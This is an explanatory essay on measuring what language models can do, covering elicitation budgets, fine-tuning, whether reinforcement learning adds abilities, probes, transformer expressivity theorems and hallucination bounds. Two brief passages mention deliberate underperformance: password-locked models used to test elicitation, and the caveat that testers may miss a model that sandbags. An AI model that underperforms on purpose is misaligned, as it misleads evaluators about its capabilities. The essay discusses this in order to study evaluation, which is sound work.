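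Splitting a budget over separate attempts also helps more on some benchmarks than on others. When the researchers divided the budget for Humanity's Last Exam into ten independent runs instead of one long one, the chance of at least one right answer rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse, presumably because a tenth of the budget was too little for the hardest problems. As with any pass@k score, someone still has to pick out the right answer among the ten.

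### Light fine-tuning

If prompts, scaffolds and bigger budgets have all failed, a tester can train the model a little to remove obstacles such as refusals or a habit of misusing a tool. But if the training examples resemble the test tasks too closely, the model may learn the skill itself, and the test then measures what training can add.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a tradeoff in training a model to show what it can already do. Using different tasks for training and testing makes the model less likely to learn the skill during training, but the training may then miss an obstacle that appears only in the test tasks. For example, if a tester trains on five of ten tasks and tests on the other five, one of the test tasks may have a problem that none of the training tasks had.

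Training on human demonstrations can make a model look worse, because the best method for a model may not be the human one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the experts would check less often, even though frequent checking may suit a model that works fast and makes many mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding results instead of imitation, but it needs a reliable way to score those results.

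Developers can also test the elicitation methods themselves. They can train a model to withhold an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then measure how much of the ability each method recovers without the password.

### When to stop

Nobody can try every prompt and scaffold, so the tester should choose a stopping rule before starting. A reasonable rule is to continue until the transcripts show no more failures with an obvious fix, several different kinds of change have stopped raising the score on the tuning tasks, and doubling the budget raises it by less than some fixed amount. The tester then runs the final evaluation on the tasks kept back. If the final score is far below the tuning score, the tester has probably fitted the setup to the tuning tasks and should not treat the final score as the model's best.

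When a model's score stops rising, the tester has found only the limit of the methods they tried. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens, which would have looked like a good reason to stop testing. But dividing the same budget among ten fresh starts produced a right answer to many more questions. McFadyen and colleagues tried one scaffold with no elaborate search methods, and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

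To put an upper bound on what a model can do, the tester needs an argument that nobody else will get better results from it. Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. If 100 full-time contractors can't get a model to do something dangerous, a lone criminal with the same model and the same published techniques probably can't either. The argument is much weaker when applied to the whole research community, and it stops holding as techniques improve, so developers have to repeat the tests. It also assumes that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which testers may fail to detect with prompts and larger budgets.

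Evaluators can run out of hard enough tasks before they run out of ways to improve a model's performance. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it chose poorly what to measure and which information to prioritise. But METR concluded that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks" and would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

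METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not dependably take over all the research and development on a frontier project lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

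## Testing whether further training supplies the ability

If a model still fails with good prompts, a good scaffold and a large budget, it may only lack the right training. Researchers can check this directly by training it on the task and testing it again. This usually costs more than testing a finished model, and the result is easy to misread because a model can memorize the training examples without learning the task.

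### The training experiment

The tester trains a model on part of a family of tasks, then tests it on cases that are longer or harder than the training examples, or worded differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, did this with four algebraic systems in unfamiliar notation, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so combining them gives BACK(ec), 30 steps back. The researchers trained small open models on 12,800 problems with one operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

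To get a curve, the tester repeats the experiment with more examples and with larger models, and plots the success rate against each.

| Cases like the training examples | New cases | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High success | Near zero, however much data or size grows | The model memorised a pattern that works only on familiar cases |
| High success | Steady gains with more data or size | A fixable gap |
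| High success | Gains that level off well short of the goal | This data or method has run out, or something deeper is in the way |
| High success | A smooth fall as the cases get longer | Small errors at each step |
| Near zero, then a sudden jump | Near zero, then a sudden jump | The model found a general method late |
| Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout | Little, until the tester has checked that the training gave the model something to learn from |

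An ability that hardly improves with model size may still improve with further training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open models, the largest with 27 billion weights, on eight kinds of planning question. Their statistical analysis found that larger models, and models using a chain of thought, were much better at working out what an action does but hardly better at working out which situations can ever arise. But the researchers tested the models as released, without training them on these questions, so the results don't show what better training data would do.

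Performance can jump suddenly during training, which makes it hard to know when to stop. Researchers call the best-known kind of jump grokking. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained small networks on sparse parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones in a few fixed positions of a string is odd. The networks first fitted the training examples but did badly on new ones. After much more training, they got the new ones right too, as a small part of the network took over from a larger part that generalised poorly. Anyone who had stopped training early would have put the task in the top row of the table.

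### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of reasoning models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The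 base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

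Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last column of the table is a calculation, not one of their results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has one chance in a thousand of being right.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Random guessing |
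|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 6% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 12% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 23% |

At 1,024 attempts, random guessing would solve 64% of the problems. Models don't guess uniformly, so one with a rough idea of the answer's size would do better, and one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer would do worse. Guessing may favour the base model, whose answers vary more, so some of its catching up could be luck. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average, against 8.0 for the trained model.

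Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. So guessing doesn't fully explain the results, though six AIME problems are too few to show how much it contributes.

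*Steepest Paths First* (2026) used a language model as a judge and counted an answer only if the reasoning was also valid. With its "thinking" mode off, the base model solved 5 of 50 hard problems in 192 attempts on a strict count, and 26 after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 25 with thinking mode on, so most of the apparent gain was available without reinforcement learning. With thinking mode on throughout, reinforcement learning raised the number only from 25 to 30.

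### The replies

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. One of the first replies, *ProRL* by Liu and colleagues (2025), argued that it would. *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) points out that *ProRL*'s evidence came from puzzles on which the base model did poorly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning. In another test in that paper, a base model had 64 tries at each of 29 GSM8K problems that it had got wrong and its trained version had got right. The base model solved all 29, but they were never very hard for it, since it was right on 23.5% of single attempts.

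Sun and colleagues report the clearest case of a new ability. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured marks on their tape, into a programming language that no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02% at 95% confidence. After training in stages, it solved them all. It can't have guessed or remembered the programs. In other tests, trained models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills they had practised, but badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

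Wang and colleagues offer a reason why training on easy steps might make hard problems solvable. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the overall rate to 17%. In their tests, the models had failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training on single operations, the models could solve 22.6% of those problems, and their success rate on the newly solvable ones averaged 60%.

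The researchers treat a model as lacking the capability if it fails all 128 attempts at a problem. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of these problems before further training. The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Going from one success in 400 attempts to three in five is a new ability for somebody who needs the problem solved, but it might not be for somebody asking where the solution came from.

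Improvement on single steps doesn't always carry over to longer tasks. *h1* (2025) started with a model that got 83% of single steps right, and found that large gains on long problems required training on gradually longer ones. In *R-Horizon* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the score on single AIME problems by 36.6%, but on chains of two by only 9.1%. Long tasks may need skills of their own, such as keeping track of earlier results.

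Two other studies found gains at every number of attempts they tried, but they stopped at fairly small numbers. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search through documents, and the trained agent's best result in 2 attempts beat the untrained agent's best in 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Zhang and colleagues' trained model was still well ahead at 64 attempts but had lost its lead by 256, so neither result rules out the untrained model overtaking the trained one with more attempts.

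*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues would therefore see little expansion on competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well, whereas pretraining did not cover Sun and colleagues' programming language at all. This explanation fits most of the results, though nobody outside the companies that train the largest models can check how well it describes those models.

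Zhang and colleagues also examined what the training had changed. They let the base model write the solution, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it made the wrong choice at a few points that no simple rule identified.

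Prompting can sometimes replace training. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that leads a model through a series of reasoning steps, and compared it with the trained thinking mode of the same Qwen3 models. In the larger models, the scaffold did as well or better on arithmetic, programming and updating probabilities. It did worse on tests of risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty, such as choosing when to stop inflating a balloon that might burst. Training may have added something there that prompts can't bring out, but a different scaffold might still match the trained mode on those tests.

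### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues described a failure that looked like a basic flaw in language models. They trained models further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". A model trained on a fact in this order could complete it, but did no better than chance when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

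Larger models also failed to produce the name from the description, as did models trained on many wordings of each fact. All those wordings put the name before the description. Training to predict the next token on them makes "composer" more probable after "Hawthorne", but does not train the model to produce "Hawthorne" after the title. A tester who plotted success against the number of wordings would have seen a flat line and might have called it a structural limit without having tried training on the opposite order.

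Berglund and colleagues also noted that a model can answer in either direction if the fact is in its prompt. So the models could make the inference but could not retrieve a fact from their weights in an order they had not been trained on. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) addressed this by changing the training data. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

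The reversal curse can therefore be fixed, but it has not gone away completely. Song and colleagues still listed it among the failures of language models in February 2026, and ordinary pretraining still runs in one direction. Famous facts appear online in both orders, so the problem probably remains mostly for obscure ones. A model with a search tool can often get around it by finding and reading a sentence that states the fact.

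### Looking inside the model

Training experiments are expensive, but researchers may be able to tell whether one is necessary by examining the model's internal states. They can train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the numbers a layer of the network computes for each token. If the probe does well where the model's output is wrong, the model may already have the ability, and a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might bring it out. If the probe does no better than chance, the model more likely has to learn the ability.

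Huang and colleagues gave models a planning problem with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was valid. They also trained probes to judge the same thing from the models' internal states. On average across the Qwen3.5 models, the probes were right 66% of the time and the models' outputs 50%.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32.0% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18.0% |

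In 32.0% of cases, the model seemed to have the right answer internally but gave the wrong one in its output, and in 18.0% both were wrong. The researchers would have found almost the same figures, 33% and 17%, if the outputs had been coin flips unrelated to the probe. Some of the 32.0% must also be lucky guesses by the probe, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. We therefore can't conclude that the models knew the answer in 32.0% of cases and failed to say it.

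The results for separate tasks are more informative. The probe was right 88% of the time about what state an action would lead to, and in 45% of cases the probe was right and the model's output was wrong. This is good evidence that the models had information they weren't expressing. On whether an action could ever become possible, the probe was right only about 58% of the time, so there was little information for a prompt to bring out.

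Even a very accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a model's internal state contains the last digit of a number. A probe can learn to compute from that digit whether the number is even, though the model itself may never do so. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes as expected. A poor probe does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, since it may be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

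Huang and colleagues ran one test of whether their categories of failure were meaningful. They gave a model extra information about which situations could arise in each problem, and expected this to help most where both the probe and the output had been wrong. The information corrected 14.3% of those cases and 12.2% of the cases where only the output had been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison was probably too small to be conclusive, but it does not support using the probe to decide which failures need training.

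The same intervention was more useful for locating the difficulty. On questions about whether a situation could be reached, giving the model the complete list of reachable facts raised accuracy from 55% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy was only 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. Since the model was much better at using the list than at producing it, a developer who wanted to train the ability could start with producing the list.

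### What training needs

An ability may be out of reach in practice even if some setting of the architecture's weights would produce it. Training needs enough examples, a usable signal of success, and someone willing to pay for it.

Some tasks have few examples to learn from. Sun and colleagues could generate 742 training puzzles with a program, but the only real constitutional crises to learn from are the few that have happened. Adding more examples may not help if they are all of one kind, as the reversal curse showed.

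The signal is often the hardest to supply. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why with the formula behind GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answer more or less probable according to its advantage,

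Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all 16 are right, which is one reason why problems at the edge of a model's ability are the most useful.

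A rare success may not help much either. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues that on long tasks, the first rewards often go to attempts that made mistakes but reached the right answer by luck. Rewarding these attempts doesn't teach the model a reliable method, so the score can stay near zero for a long time before it jumps.

When Sun and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, the model made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but the model still hardly ever wrote a fully correct program. They succeeded by starting with this partial credit and then switching to pass or fail. Even then, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%. A tester who tried only one kind of reward, or stopped after 400 steps, would have reported that reinforcement learning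 couldn't teach this task.

A teacher can also supply the missing signal. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained the model on a few worked solutions written by a teacher, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new methods may have come from the teacher, so this result does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

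Some of the gain Cai and colleagues found may also come from elicitation. Before their training, Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of the 2025 AIME problems in 256 attempts per problem, about half of what random guessing would achieve. Zhang and colleagues got 68.3% from the base version of that model on four years of AIME problems, with the same number of attempts. If a setup limits a model's score this much before training, almost any training will appear to help.

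Whether this kind of experiment is practical depends mostly on how long each attempt takes and how quickly somebody can check it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so 450 steps took about 346,000 attempts. That many is feasible when the model writes a short program and a computer tests it in moments. If each attempt took an hour, they would take about 39 years of machine time, though many machines could share the work. Nobody could run this experiment for a task like choosing a research programme, where the result may not be clear for years.

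Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another. Wang and colleagues found that their Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models mostly did not. A developer should therefore repeat the old tests after training and include any losses when judging the results.

When training fails, the tester should first check whether the model had any successes to reward and whether the examples covered the tested task. If both conditions were met, and larger models and different training methods fail in the same way, a structural limit becomes more plausible, though training that nobody has tried might still work.

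## What proofs about an architecture do and do not rule out

A proof can apply to every possible setting of a network's weights, so it can cover every way of training the model, which nobody could do by trying them all. Theorists have proved several limits of this kind, some about transformers and some about language models in general. These theorems usually support much narrower conclusions than the ones commentators sometimes draw from them, such as that chatbots can't reason or will never stop making things up.

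### Five questions for a theorem

1. Which models does it cover? The 1969 theorems on perceptrons, for instance, were about much simpler networks than today's.
2. Which resources does it hold fixed? Many theorems let the input grow without limit while the number of layers stays the same.
3. Is it about the worst case or the typical case? A model that fails on one input in a trillion still "fails on some inputs".
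4. Does success have to be exact? If only perfection counts, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has failed.
5. May the model take extra steps or use tools? A limit on answering at once may disappear when the model can write out its working or run a program.

### Five cups and a ball

Suppose there are five cups in a row with a ball under one of them. Someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as "first and fourth", and then asks where the ball is. A person would follow the ball from one swap to the next. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this for a long list, because it processes all the swaps in parallel and has a fixed number of layers.

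To find out what such a model can compute, theorists compare it with a circuit of gates, simple units that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. An AND gate outputs a one if all its inputs are ones, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it.

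A yes-or-no problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it for inputs of every length n, with a depth that stays the same as n grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Multiplication is in TC0, even though the schoolbook method passes carries along one at a time. The limits of TC0 therefore don't rule out a transformer multiplying 7,346 by 8,219 in a single pass.

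*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main results. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers, calculates with about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length, and answers in one pass, it can solve only problems in TC0. The proof turns the transformer into a circuit. Attention is the hardest part of a layer to imitate. It averages up to n numbers, which majority gates can do in a fixed depth. Joining a fixed number of these layers gives a circuit whose depth is also fixed.

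The cup problem is in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs but whose depth may grow in proportion to log n. One method merges neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement of the cups, then merges those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one is left. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Nobody knows a method that takes a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length. Such a method exists for four cups, so five is the smallest number of cups for which none is known.

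Nobody has proved that a fixed-depth transformer can't track five cups in one pass either. The cup problem is one of the hardest in NC1, meaning that if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain all of NC1. The claim that the transformer can't do it therefore depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but proofs that two such classes differ are very hard to find. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC0 equals P, the seemingly far larger class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n).

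Small experiments match the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of the five at random.

The limits that can be proved depend on which resources are held fixed. If the precision is a constant number of bits instead of log n, the transformer falls into an even smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Circuits in AC0 can't tell whether most of the digits in a long string are ones. Real models do calculate with a constant number of bits, as this result assumes, but it applies only as strings get longer without limit, and real models have a maximum input length. For any fixed number of swaps, some transformer with enough layers can track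 the cups, so the useful question about a real model is how many swaps it can handle.

### What a few more layers add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give an answer. They prove that a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can track n swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 45 layers for a thousand swaps and 85 for a million. A model with 80 layers, as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had in 2024, could in principle track about 262,000 swaps in one pass. The method is the merging of pairs described above, with a few layers for each round.

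They also checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each model was still at least 95% accurate. Each additional 4.8 layers roughly doubled that length. On their fitted line, it is about 23 rearrangements for a 6-layer model and about 310 for a 24-layer model. Widening the network helped far less, since doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 500 trillion, up from the initial 512, to match the 24-layer model.

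A looped transformer gets extra depth by running the same layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows with the length of the input, the model's depth is not fixed, so the TC0 theorem does not apply to it. Thinking Machines released a looped transformer, Inkling 2 Mini, in November, though it is small and well behind the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The same five questions apply to theorems about what a model *can* do. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that an 80-layer transformer can tell whether two points in a network are connected, for networks of up to about 2 billion points. But their construction for n points adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, which is a billion tokens for a network of only 1,000 points.

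### What writing out the steps adds

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can note the ball's position after every swap. To write each new position, it only has to look up the previous position and the next swap, which it can do with a fixed number of layers. Tracking a thousand swaps then takes about a thousand short notes.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a model gains from different numbers of steps. The table combines their results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

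| Tokens written before answering an input of length n | What the model can solve | Five cups, any number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, and some harder ones | Yes |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |
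| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve | Yes |

A model can track the cups with about log n extra layers, but it would need more than about log n extra tokens to do so with a chain of thought. A layer updates every token at once, so it can merge hundreds of pairs of swaps in one round, while each step in a chain of thought adds only one token.

The proof for P shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and looks up what it wrote there.

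With enough steps, a transformer can express a solution to any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof assumes a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention goes entirely to the tokens with the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind real models use, can simulate any Turing machine if their chain of thought is unlimited.

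The number of tokens required may still be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million tokens of working, and one that takes n³ steps needs a billion. The theorem also applies only to a model that makes no errors, while in a real model small errors can add up over a long chain. A model with a command line can largely avoid these problems in the cups task by writing a program of a few lines, which can track the cups through millions of swaps.

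### Weights that exist but training does not find

Expressivity is what an architecture could compute with some setting of its weights. If an architecture provably cannot compute something, no training method can change that. A proof that it can compute something is much weaker evidence about real models, because training may never find the right weights.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where training misses a solution that exists. The task was again to tell which points in a network are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this perfectly if no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart, so two layers can handle distances of up to nine links.

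They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random networks of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random networks. But when the 20 points formed two separate chains of ten, the models got almost none of the networks completely right, even though the longest path in these chains is nine links, which is within the range the theory allows. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not help.

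The models had learned a shortcut. They assumed that two points were connected if each had many links, which is usually true in a random network but doesn't help with two chains. Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to the training data. If two connected points are 12 links apart, a two-layer model that follows paths can't follow one that long, so it wrongly answers that they are not connected, while a model that uses the shortcut may get it right. If many of the training networks contain such pairs, training strengthens the shortcut. When the researchers removed the networks whose paths were too long for the model, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the general method.

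The proof that suitable weights exist was a good reason to change the training data when training failed on chains, even with more layers. Without the proof, a tester might have blamed the architecture. In the experiments on rearranging five objects, by contrast, training got close to what the theory allows, possibly because no shortcut works there, since missing a single rearrangement can leave any object in any position.

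### A proof that every model makes mistakes

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unfounded as if it were fact. Several papers prove that hallucination is inevitable, including *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin et al., 2025). Both use the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor made famous with a nineteenth-century proof about infinite sets.

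The argument starts by listing every model in some class and every possible question. The table shows the start of such a list for yes-or-no questions. The last row defines the "right" answers by reversing each model's answer on the diagonal.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
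| "Right" answer | no | yes | no |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof can use infinitely many questions for each model instead of one. Larger models and better training don't help, because the list already includes every version of every model.

This proof is valid, but its "right" answers come from reversing the models' answers, so they have nothing to do with the geography or medicine that people ask chatbots about. Some program may still be able to give all of them. If the list contains only programs that run in polynomial time, a slower program can compute the diagonal and reverse it. To rule out every possible program, the proof has to define right answers that no program could produce in full, and nobody could build a reliable source for those by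 any method.

The argument also does not determine the error rate, which can be very low even if a model makes infinitely many mistakes. For example, a model that is wrong about exactly one string of each length makes only one mistake among the 141 trillion strings of ten letters. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a strong version of the inevitability theorem, then argues that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes.

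In the diagonal argument, "I don't know" also counts as a mistake, because the right answer to every question is yes or no. If declining were acceptable, a model that declined every question would never hallucinate. The theorem shows only that no model in the class can answer every question correctly, which is much less surprising than the claim that every model must hallucinate.

A proof that the error rate never reaches zero is no evidence against it falling from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. *The Scaling Trap*, an essay by the blogger guillermopower subtitled "Five Limits AI Will Never Outgrow", reads too much into the theorem when it presents Mohsin and colleagues' results as a reason to doubt that models will keep getting more reliable as they grow.

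### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a bound that involves a rate. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, which a model can't work out from anything else it knows. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of such birthdays, and 2,000 of them give a birthday that appears only once in the data. The next such statement has about a 20% chance (2,000 in 10,000) of giving a birthday that isn't in the data, according to an old statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate.

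A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives match how often things actually occur in text like its training data. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't know which of the 365 days is right, so nearly all of the new birthdays it produces will be false. In general, the rate of hallucination on such facts is at least about

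share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration,

minus some terms that are usually small.

The bound holds for any architecture, so replacing the transformer would not remove it. It applies to a model that generates statements freely after pretraining, when its probabilities tend to match its data. Post-training can change those probabilities, and it can train the model to answer "I don't know" when it hasn't learned somebody's birthday. The bound also implies little about facts that appear many times in the data, or about arithmetic, where the model can compute the answer.

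*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that hallucinations survive post-training largely because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that declines to answer has none, so training for high scores produces models that guess.

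They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores zero. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% confident would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% confident would gain 0.6.

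Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be much less useful than a chatbot, but it shows that the difficulty is in answering a wide range of questions accurately.

### Are hallucinations intrinsic to the architecture?

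In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that hallucinations are "intrinsic to this architecture, not mere implementation bugs". They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains any claim that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable sources, even if that claim is true. In their view, people can check words against their experience of the world, while a language model has only text that people wrote.

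The framework shows that a model can go wrong when two people type the same question in different situations, such as "Can I drive at 16?" from two countries with different laws. Unless the model finds out where they are, it can guarantee a sound answer only by limiting its answer to what is true in both countries.

The framework does not show that the architecture is to blame, though. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out the statistical features of the models, so nothing in their mathematics distinguishes a transformer from any other system that learns from text. A clerk who used a library to answer letters would have the same trouble with the question about driving. A refusal that makes no claims can't contain an unsupported one, so a model that declines in this way when it lacks support is not hallucinating by their definition. They mention refusals as an extension of the framework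 and recommend better data, tools and verification to make sound answers more common.

### Rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas including law, health and software engineering. The firm published a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It defines the hallucination rate as

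wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

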